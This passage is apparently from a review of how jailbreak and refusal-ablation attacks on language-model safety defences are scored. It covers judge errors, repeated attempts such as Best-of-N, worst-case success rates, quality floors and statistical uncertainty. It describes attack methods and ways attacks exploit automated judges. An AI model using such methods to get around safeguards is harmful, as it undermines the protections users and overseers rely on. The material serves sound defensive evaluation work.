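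Most use of modified models also can't be observed. Sokhansanj found only one modified model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service for running models online, which suggests that people mostly run them on their own or rented machines, where nobody can count the requests.

The counts could still help test a defence like DDO. If a developer released a hardened model, researchers could track how soon altered copies appeared, how many people posted them and how well the copies worked, and compare the results with those for a similar model released without the defence.

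## How success is judged and how many attempts are counted

In Franco's test, the ranking of two Claude models reversed when the number of judges who had to agree changed, even though the responses were the same. An attack success rate depends on what the judge counts as harmful help, how often the judge makes mistakes, and how many tries the attacker gets at each request.

### Where to draw the line

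Refusal-phrase matching and binary classifiers mark each attack as a success or a failure. A graded judge scores how much help the response gives, and human reviewers can do either. The choice of method matters most when a model refuses but still provides part of the answer.

In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) turned 81 harmful requests into 1,104 test prompts and sent them to each of three models. A judge model sorted the responses into four levels: full refusal, a partial leak, most of the requested information, and full compliance. Counting only full compliance gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 22.6%. Their weighted rate, which scores the four levels as 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, was 52.7%. Two more rates can be calculated for the same responses from the study's refusal rates and severity breakdown.

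| What counts as success | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only | 15.0% | 25.8% | 26.9% | 22.6% |
| Most or all of the information | about 51% | about 68% | about 74% | about 64% |
| Anything except a full refusal | 62.5% | 73.8% | 77.4% | about 71% |
| Weighted by level | 42.8% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 52.7% |

The binary rate missed a lot of leakage mainly because its threshold was strict. Many judges would count a response that gives most of the requested information as a success, and a binary rate with that threshold would be higher than the weighted one. The weighted rate also doesn't mean that about half the attacks succeeded, because a score of 50% could come from full compliance on half the requests and refusal on the rest, or from partial answers to all of them.

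The judge's verdicts matched a manual check on 91% of 100 responses, but a second judge model gave the same verdict on only 76.6% of 150. The judge was given only the category of harm, not the original request, so it couldn't check whether a response contained the requested details. Many of the prompts gave the request a legitimate-sounding purpose, and some of the "leaks" may be ordinary information about preventing crime.

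In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three judges score responses on a five-point scale and counted a success when at least two gave a 4 or 5. The judges disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was hard or soft, which doesn't affect the attack success rate, and they agreed on all four successes. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the pilot covered only 15 conversations, so one more success would have raised the rate from 26.7% to 33.3%. The three judges were also the three models under attack, so each judged its own responses.

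### How often judges are wrong

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared nine automated judges with people on 1,361 responses. Five people rated each response, and the researchers took the median as the correct score. The table shows five of the judges, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the attacks matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order.

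| Judge | Average bias | Average error | Average error on harmful responses | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

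Phrase matching greatly exaggerated the attacks' success and tended to rank the weaker attacks above the stronger ones. Average error can also mislead. The moderation tool missed most of the harm, but its average error was lower than GPT-4 Judge's because only about a quarter of the responses contained any harm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for current judges. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models and collected responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. Human reviewers then labelled 6,642 of them. Four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier, did little better than guessing, with an average accuracy of 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests.

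The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different kinds of responses. Souly and colleagues included many that were easy to judge, such as plain refusals. The later study excluded every response that the StrongREJECT judge classified as safe, so its accuracy figures apply to suspicious responses, not to a typical test set. The result is still worrying because suspicious responses determine the attack success rate.

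The paper gives conflicting figures for how many of the flagged responses were really harmful. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but swaps the percentages, labelling them 78% and 22%. If the counts are right, nearly four in five flags were false alarms. The paper also reports that responses became rarer as the harm rating rose, which supports the counts.

The human reviewers in the two studies also had different standards. Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether a response would help an attacker. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reviewers looked at whether the model tried to comply, and counted harmful instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work. Faulty instructions alone therefore can't explain the false alarms in that study.

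Other recent studies also found large differences between judges. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 279 conversations, and three judge models then labelled the same ones. The judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, were 86%, 66% and 62%. The students also disagreed with each other on some conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

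*MultiBreak* (2026) found that Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers, while GPT-4.1-mini raised fewer false alarms but matched human judgments less often. This matters for the repeated attack on DDO because Llama Guard 2 was the only judge there, although *MultiBreak* may have used a different version.

Using several judges helps show how uncertain an attack success rate (ASR) is. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlations between judges and warns against treating any single judge's ASR as the truth. But a panel can't correct mistakes that its members share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously about the responses to some requests but were consistently wrong.

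### Attacks that fool the judge

Nasr and colleagues warn that an attacker can find text that fools the judge guiding the attack, because judges are machine learning models too. When they attacked the defence StruQ, their attacking model learned to raise its score by exploiting language models' tendency to repeat text, which revealed nothing about the defence.

In the attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers, the attacking model was optimizing a score that came partly from the HarmBench classifier, so the manual check of the successes was essential. Automatic scoring failed in some cases in the human contest, where people had to settle appeals.

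*A Coin Flip for Safety* included an attack that trains on a judge's verdicts. Across the attacks the paper tracked, human harm ratings showed no clear increase as the attacks progressed. Evaluators can reduce the risk that an attack exploits the judge's mistakes by hiding the judge's scores from the attacker, as Owiredu-Ashley did, or by using a different judge for the final count. A different judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes.

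### When the model is broken

An attack or a defence can damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense, and phrase matching counts that nonsense as compliance. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for attacking GPT-4 with requests translated into Scots Gaelic, and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent.

Their own judge therefore scores usefulness as well as willingness:

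$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two scores run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse but contains nothing specific or convincing gets 0, the same as a refusal. This is right for measuring how much help an attacker gets, but it means that a defence that left a model unable to write at all would get the best possible result.

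Judges could therefore count the incoherent text that Circuit Breakers can produce as either a successful or a failed attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that such text may make judges even less reliable, but the study didn't test any defences. Reading a sample of the Circuit Breakers responses that Llama Guard 2 flagged before any attack would show whether they contained help or gibberish.

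Souly and colleagues also measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's ability, separately from its willingness to comply. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training, so any drop in its score had to come from worse answers. They then gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that made safety-trained models most willing to comply tended to make the answers worse.

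After editing a model's weights, evaluators can use the same approach by checking the model's answers to harmless questions of similar difficulty. The conversation scores in the phase experiment roughly serve this purpose, and Brugere and colleagues' share of coherent answers detects gibberish. Neither measure would detect fluent but incorrect instructions. To make such errors easier to spot, Souly and colleagues chose requests whose answers reviewers could verify and which a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

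### What repeated attempts add

Many attackers can try again after a refusal. Suppose that each try at request $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of success and that the tries are independent. The expected share of $n$ requests on which at least one of $K$ tries succeeds is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

The result depends on how the chances are spread across requests, even if the average for a single try stays the same.

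| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 2% for half the requests, none for the rest | 1.0% | 9.1% | 43.4% | 50.0% |
| Certain for 1 request in 100, none for the rest | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A model with a 1% single-try rate may therefore fail on almost every request or almost none when the attacker keeps trying. For a given average single-try rate, the rate after repeated tries is highest when every request has the same chance of success, so assuming equal chances overstates the danger if some requests are much harder than others. The prompt injection results that VentureBeat listed for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this pattern. The reported rate was 4.7% after one attempt and 63.0% after 100, whereas 100 independent attempts with equal chances would have raised it to 99%.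 An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, because later tries are more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested how the randomness of a model's output affects repeated tries. For two Llama 2 models, the average success rate for one try stayed near 20% under most settings, but the chance that at least one of 49 tries succeeded rose with the randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests, while giving a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded, and that small chance adds up over many tries.

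Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with highly random sampling. At least one response was judged a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but repetition alone seems to account for much of a sophisticated attack's success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend using repetition as a baseline for any attack that gets many tries. Best-of-N, which makes a small random change to the request each time, is a stronger baseline.

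The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If a model never gives harmful help but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, the measured ASR after 100 tries is about 63%. Best-of-N is especially vulnerable because it generates many responses and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N used up to 10,000 tries per request.

The researchers corrected for false alarms by multiplying each attack success rate (ASR) by the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. For example, if a judge flagged at least one response for 80% of requests and 30% of its flags were right, the corrected rate would be 24%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because it ignores harmful responses that the judge missed, and because a request with several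 flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with only one. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

Testing thousands of tries is expensive, so evaluators may want to predict the result from a smaller number. This is hard because requests with similar results after a few tries can differ widely after many. The first two rows of the table differ by only half a percentage point after 10 tries but by 20 points after 100. Recording the number of successes for each request helps a little. In 10 tries, about 4 out of 1,000 requests would succeed at least twice in the first row, and about 8 in the second. An evaluator can fit a distribution of chances of success to such counts and use it to predict results for larger budgets.

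But the prediction depends heavily on requests that never succeeded in the small test. A request with a 1% chance fails ten times in a row about 90% of the time, so after ten failures we can't tell it from a request that never succeeds. A prediction for 10,000 tries is therefore largely an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Running all 10,000 tries on a random sample of requests would test that assumption with a fraction of the compute needed to run them on every request.

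### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs) meaningfully. Conceptual coherence requires the rates to estimate quantities worth comparing, with the same meaning of success and suitable assumptions about the attacker. Measurement validity requires the test to measure those quantities accurately, which depends on the requests and the judge.

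Their example of a comparison that fails the coherence condition comes from a study by Huang and colleagues. On a Llama 2 model, the study reported success rates of 0.89 for its own attack and 0.31 for an older attack, GCG. The new attack generated 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. GCG searched for an effective piece of text to add to the request, but generated only one response. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The two rates therefore don't show which attack is better.

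Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 texts from its search succeeds. This would equalize the number of responses but not the effort. Nasr and colleagues note that a standard GCG run takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. A comparison for attackers with limited computation would have to count those queries too.

Measurement validity can fail even if both studies use the same judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The expected ASR for one try per request is

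$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. Let $t$ be the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ for one model, its measured rate is 60%. If $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ for the other, its measured rate is 46%. The measured rates differ only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. Evaluators therefore need to check the judge separately for each model and attack, rather than rely on an overall accuracy figure. The same applies to comparisons between defences, especially if only one of them produces incoherent text.

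The requests can also make a comparison invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from one benchmark that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that only one clearly did, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high ASR on such requests may mean only that the model answered reasonable questions. Repeated requests also distort the rate, because one weakness can count many times. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, asked for bomb-making instructions.

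Readers often can't check any of this, because many papers omit the exact calculation behind their rates, and the published code often leaves it out too. Correcting a comparison afterwards usually requires a record of every attempt and response. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

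## How to calculate and report a worst-case rate

After choosing a judge and a number of tries, evaluators still have to combine the results of several attacks. "Worst case" can mean at least three quantities, and the ranking of the defences in the DDO phase experiment depends on which one evaluators use.

### Three definitions

Suppose that evaluators run every attack in a set $S$ on the same $n$ requests. As before, $J(x_i, y_i^a)$ is 1 if the judge sees harmful compliance in the response to request $x_i$ under attack $a$, and 0 if not. The maximum of the average rates is

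$$W_{\text{attack}} = \max_{a \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i^a).$$

This figure suits an attacker who has to pick one attack and use it for everything. The per-prompt worst case takes the maximum before the average:

$$W_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in S} J(x_i, y_i^a).$$

The worst-case rate measures how often an attacker succeeds if they can try every attack on each request and need only one to work. A small example with four requests and two attacks shows how far apart the two figures can be.

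| Request | Attack A | Attack B | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 2 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 3 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 4 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each attack succeeds half the time, so the maximum of the averages is 50%, but an attacker with both gets an answer to every request. If A and B had succeeded on the same two requests, both figures would be 50%. In general,

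$$W_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; W_{\text{prompt}} \;\le\; \min\Bigl(1, \sum_{a \in S} \mathrm{ASR}(a)\Bigr).$$

Muhamed and colleagues report the maximum of the averages, so their 65% for DDO and 58% for RepBend are the success rates at the most successful phase against each defence. They publish one rate per phase but no results for individual requests, so readers can calculate only bounds on the per-prompt figure. For this version of DDO, it lies between 65% and 100%. For ReFAT, it would lie between 9% and 22% if the attacker stopped after six phases, because the rates for those phases add up to 22%.

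The same researchers also define a capability-constrained ASR, which ignores any attack that damages the model too much. If $U(a)$ is the quality of the model under attack $a$ and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable quality,

$$\text{CC-ASR}_\tau = \max_{a \in S,\; U(a) \ge \tau} \mathrm{ASR}(a).$$

They call a defence $(q, \tau)$-deterrent if this rate is below $q$. The definition is meant to separate attacks that leave the model useful from those that succeed only by making it useless. However, they compare the defences mainly by the plain maximum and report the quality scores alongside it.

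### Why image researchers take the worst case for each image

AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, counts an image as safe only if all four of its attacks fail on that image. Croce and Hein combine different attacks for two reasons. Some attacks fail badly against some classifiers, though in their tests at least one of the four always worked well. Attacks with similar average success rates may also succeed on different images, in which case reporting only the highest rate would understate the danger.

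The per-image figure also matches what the designers claim. A robust classifier is supposed to keep the right label for a given picture whatever small change the attacker makes, so one successful change refutes the claim for that picture. The attacker can work on each picture separately and see at once whether the label has changed. Evaluators save time too, since they need to run each new attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones. (If they do this, they can no longer calculate every attack's own average.)

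AutoAttack is still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a July study that also measures the robustness of image classifiers, ran it on 1,024 images per model. The study attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, variety of attacks and automatic checks that each attack has run for long enough.

An attack on a language model's weights is different because it produces one altered model that answers every request. The maximum of the averages is a good measure for someone who downloads a single altered copy, since they get that copy's average rate. If someone makes many copies and can put each request to all of them, the per-prompt figure is better.

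Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM, the defence meant to make retraining backfire, on BeaverTails. They measured 58% with one pre-selected ablation setting and 73% with 96 settings, and the definition accounts for the gap. The higher figure assumes that the attacker can recognise a good answer among 96. The attacker can easily spot a refusal but may find it harder to tell when instructions are wrong.

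### What a quality floor does to the DDO results

The phase experiment includes a conversation score (MT-Bench, out of 10) for every phase, so anyone can recalculate its results with a quality floor, meaning a minimum score. The table below gives the highest success rate among phases that met the floor. It counts the unattacked model as phase 0, because an attacker can always send plain requests.

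| Defence | No floor | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 2% |
| Circuit Breakers | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 32% |
| RepBend | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 43% | 28% |
| ReFAT | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | no phase qualifies |
| DDO, rank 8 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 29% | 28% | 6% |
| DDO, rank 8, tuned | 75% | 66% | 52% | 31% | 31% | 1% |

With no floor or a floor of 6, RepBend has a lower worst-case attack success rate than the first DDO version (58% versus 65%). With a floor of 7, DDO has the lower rate (28% versus 43%). An attacker who wants a model that still converses well therefore does worse against DDO than against RepBend, which supports the researchers' argument that successful attacks on DDO degrade the model. A floor of 7 does not lower the rate for Circuit Breakers, because the attack reached 75% while the model still scored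 7.11.

ReFAT's fall from 60% to 0% makes the defence look stronger than it is. None of its attacked versions scored above 4.40, so only the unattacked model meets a minimum score of 5 or more. The phased attack therefore gives an attacker nothing usable, but the automated weight edit succeeded 85.3% of the time against the same defence without triggering the study's warning about degraded output.

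DDO's phase 4 falls 0.02 short of a floor of 7, but including it would only raise DDO's rate from 28% to 29%. Phase 5 matters far more. It had the 65% success rate and a score of 6.17, so DDO ranks behind RepBend with a floor of 6 and well ahead with a floor of 6.5. The conversation test has only 80 questions. If the scores for individual questions had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average would have a standard error of about 0.22, which is too large to be confident that phase 5's true average is above 6 or that it is below 6.5. RepBend's erratic scores suggest that the real error may be larger.

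A strict floor can also make an undefended model look safer than a defended one. At a floor of 7.5, the undefended model appears to comply with only 2% of requests, far fewer than RepBend, because the attacker's most successful phase scored 7.47 and is excluded. Evaluators should choose a floor before they see the results and also publish the rates at several other floors.

Some evaluators set the floor as a share of the model's original quality. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested a defence that strips commands from untrusted text and labels the rest by how far the model should trust it. To limit the harm done by the defence itself, Shkolnikov required the defended model to keep at least 95% of the undefended model's quality. In the final test it kept 96%, completing 22 of 30 ordinary tasks while the undefended model completed 23. One more failure would have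 lowered the figure to 91%.

In the phase experiment, a floor of 90% of the undefended model's score would be 7.10. DDO's phase 3 scored 7.09, so its capability-constrained rate would drop from 28% to 10%, while Circuit Breakers would clear the floor by 0.01 points and keep its rate of 75%. A relative floor is no more precise than the scores used to calculate it. If evaluators use one, they should base it on the undefended model's score. Otherwise, a defence that makes the model worse also lowers the floor that the attacker has to meet.

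The choice of quality measure can matter as much as the minimum score required. After Kuo and colleagues ablated refusal in a model defended with TAR, its score on the MMLU knowledge test rose slightly, from 47.4% to 48.4%. Its score for following ordinary instructions, which measures overlap with reference answers, fell from 28.9 to 21.6. The attack would therefore meet a quality floor based on MMLU but probably not one based on instruction following.

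Kuo and colleagues also point out that an attacker can send harmless requests to the intact model and only harmful ones to the altered copy. For this attacker, harmless questions of similar difficulty would give a better floor than general conversation.

### Sampling error

A success rate on a small set of requests is only an estimate of the rate on others like them. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate on $n$ requests, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable 95% range for the true rate:

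$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If the phase experiment used 100 requests, as its whole-number rates suggest, the interval is 55% to 74% for DDO and 48% to 67% for RepBend. The formula also works for rates near zero, where the more familiar "plus or minus" formula is unreliable. For example, DDO's 0% at phase 1 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

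If two defences face separate samples of requests, the 95% margin for the difference between their rates is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}}.$$

For rates of 65% and 58% on 100 requests each, the margin is about 13 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 20 points in RepBend's favour to 6 points in DDO's. Reducing the margin to 7 points would take about 370 requests per defence. DDO's 15-point lead at a quality floor of 7 is slightly larger than its margin, which is also about 13 points.

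The defences probably faced the same requests, so a paired test would be better. A paired test uses only the requests on which one defence held and the other failed. If the attack succeeded only against DDO on $b$ requests and only against RepBend on $c$, the gap is $(b - c)/n$. If the defences were equally good, these $b + c$ requests would split between the two groups like tosses of a fair coin. The table shows three splits that give a gap of 7 requests out of 100. The last column gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the defences were equally good.

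| Only DDO fails | Only RepBend fails | 95% margin for the 7-point gap | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 5 points | 2% |
| 17 | 10 | 10 points | 25% |
| 27 | 20 | 13 points | 38% |

The gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two defences disagreed on nine requests or fewer. This seems unlikely for defences that work so differently, but checking it would require the verdicts on individual requests.

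Shkolnikov's study shows why intervals matter when comparing attack success rates. Fixed prompt injections succeeded against the defence 6% of the time, with an interval of 3% to 12%. The most successful adaptive attackers succeeded 13% of the time, but this result comes from only 30 scenarios and its interval is 5% to 30%. Because the intervals overlap so much, adaptation may have helped a great deal or not at all.

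None of the 12 attempts in that study to trigger a forbidden action succeeded. That result alone is compatible with a true success rate of up to 24%. Shkolnikov relies instead on a proof that the surrounding program, which controls all actions, never lets untrusted text authorise one. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with that program, and it doesn't cover what the model writes.

### Picking the best phase inflates the rate

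Taking the maximum of several noisy rates introduces an upward bias. Suppose that eight phases all have a true success rate of 60% and that evaluators test each on a separate sample of 100 requests. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the highest of eight such results is on average about 1.42 standard errors above the true value:

$$60 + 1.42 \times 4.9 \approx 67\%.$$

The bias grows with the number of attempts. The automated weight edit tries 200 settings. If each had a true success rate of 60%, the highest measured rate would average about 73%.

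Real phases share the same requests, so their errors tend to be correlated, which makes the bias smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the average maximum over eight phases would be 65% instead of 67%. The bias is largest when several phases are nearly tied, as with Circuit Breakers, where six consecutive phases gave rates between 63% and 75%. DDO's 65% is nine points above its next best phase, so luck probably contributed less to it.

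Because of this bias, the chosen attack may succeed less often on new requests than the published maximum. The measured worst case is therefore guaranteed to be a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could do only for the tested requests, assuming the judge's verdicts are correct. The researchers checked that three identical runs gave the same directions, but all three used the same data, so the check doesn't show how the attack would perform on new requests.

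Evaluators can avoid the bias by choosing the phase on one set of requests and measuring its success on another. Each phase takes about two minutes, so a second set of 100 requests would add little time. The held-out rate is a fair estimate for the chosen phase, but that phase may not be the best one. The single setting that Kuo and colleagues selected against SEAM on HarmBench reached only 8%. Five selected settings together reached 90%, so at least one of them must have reached 18% or more alone. On average, the held-out rate underestimates the worst-case rate and the ordinary maximum overestimates it, so publishing both gives readers a range.

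Shkolnikov also separated selection from measurement. The search program chose among candidate versions of the defence using a paired bootstrap, which draws test cases at random with replacement, keeps both versions' results on each case together, and repeats the comparison 2,000 times. It then measured the surviving versions again on a larger sample, and Shkolnikov tested the chosen one once on new material. Evaluators could use the same bootstrap for a worst-case rate, as long as they pick the best phase again in every resample.

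### The maximum depends on the attacks

Muhamed and colleagues tested the same defences against several kinds of attack but reported the results separately. The table below adds the attacks one kind at a time and gives the highest attack success rate so far. The prompt attacks are GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewording the request.

| Defence | Single-pass ablation | With prompt attacks | With weight edit | With eight phases |
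|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% | 75% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 58% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 30.6% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DDO, rank 8 | 0.1% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 65% |

The best defence differs by column. It is DDO against ablation alone, ReFAT once the prompt attacks are included, Circuit Breakers after the weight edit, and RepBend after the phases. A designer could make any of these four defences look best by reporting accurate results only up to the column where it is best.

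ReFAT's lead over Circuit Breakers in the second column is only 1.5 points and means little. The columns also differ in their benchmarks and judging. The researchers used one judge for the eight phases but averaged the verdicts of three for the other attacks. ReFAT's rise from 60% to 85.3% therefore doesn't measure exactly what the weight edit adds, although a different choice of judge would have to shift the rate by 25 points to explain it.

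More attacks of the same type may add nothing. The weight edit raises ReFAT's worst case by 25 points over the phased attack but doesn't change RepBend's. For image classifiers, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* builds its set of attacks automatically, favouring those that add the most success per extra step of computation. Evaluators of language models could add attacks on the same principle, and would gain more from a new kind of attack than from a tenth variation on ablation.

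Evaluators also need to know when to stop each attack. In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues advised evaluators to use adaptive and varied attacks and to check that each one has converged, meaning that more steps no longer improve it. A few flat results are weak evidence of convergence, as ReFAT's late collapse in the phase experiment showed.

### One figure or several

One reason to report a single worst-case figure is that attackers use whatever works, so a defence is only as strong as its result against the best attack. A single number is also easy to compare, and it stops designers from highlighting the attacks that failed.

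But a single figure doesn't distinguish between very different attackers. DDO's 0.1% rate under single-pass ablation reflects the risk from someone who runs a basic public tool and gives up, while its 65% rate reflects the risk from someone who repeats the attack for ten minutes.

Reporting results by attacker effort avoids part of this problem. In the phase experiment, the attacker's success rate first passed 50% after one phase against the undefended model, three against Circuit Breakers, five against both versions of DDO, six against RepBend and seven against ReFAT. At two minutes a phase, that is 2 to 14 minutes. Attacks took slightly longer to pass 50% against the trained defences other than Circuit Breakers than against DDO, but an extra two to four minutes would not deter an attacker.

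Results by attacker knowledge are useful too. Shkolnikov tested one attacker with a reconstructed copy of part of the defence and another who saw only the system's answers, with ten attempts per scenario. Both succeeded 13% of the time, so secrecy seems to have added little protection, although with 30 scenarios each a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. (The attacker who saw only answers also had a judge model to report whether each attempt had worked.)

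Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to define the quantity they want to know before measuring it, so that they can tell which comparisons make sense. The definition states what counts as success, what kinds of request matter, what the attacker can do, and how individual results combine into a rate. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Adding patients would reduce the statistical error, but the comparison would still be meaningless. Comparing DDO's maximum over phases with SEAM's per-prompt rate over 96 settings is the same kind of mistake. Their framework covers only attacks through prompts, but this requirement extends easily to changes to a model's weights.

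Designers should publish the results for each attack and budget, with one worst-case figure as a summary, because readers can't recover the separate results from the maximum alone. Having more numbers also makes it easier to emphasize a favorable one, so designers should name and define the main figure before running the test.

Researchers could also release the judge's verdict on every request under every attack. For the phase experiment, this would be about 5,400 verdicts, covering 100 requests, six models and nine phases, including the unattacked one. Anyone could then calculate all three worst-case rates, apply a different quality floor and run a paired test. The file wouldn't need to contain any harmful answers.

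The table below lists what a report should contain, with the phase experiment on the first rank-8 version of DDO as an example.

| Item | What to report | Example: DDO under repeated ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what the test rules out | Attacker has the weights and knows about DDO, but has no original model and does no retraining |
| Attacks | Every attack, its own success rate, and the rule for combining them | Ablation repeated with fresh measurements; maximum of the average rates |
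| Budget | Attempts, computing time and human time | Eight phases, or 15 to 20 minutes on one A100 |
| Stopping rule | How the attacker picks a result, on which requests, and whether the rate was still rising | Best of eight phases, apparently picked on the test requests; the peak came at phase 5 |
| Judge | Who decides, what counts as success, and how often the judge is wrong | Llama Guard 2 alone; no error rate for these responses |
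| Quality | Quality of the attacked model at the reported phase, and rates at several floors | 6.17 out of 10; 65% with a floor of 6, 28% with a floor of 7 |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests answered, with and without the defence | 94.0% of harmless look-alikes, compared with 94.8% undefended |
| Uncertainty | Number of requests, an interval, paired comparisons and a held-out rate | No interval or held-out rate; about 55% to 74% if the test used 100 requests |
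| Undefended baseline | The same attacks, judge and budget on the original model | 73% after one phase, with a score of 7.47 |
| Defence cost | Computing time, including the search for good settings, and any loss of ability | About 2 minutes per run before the search; 3.4 points on MMLU |
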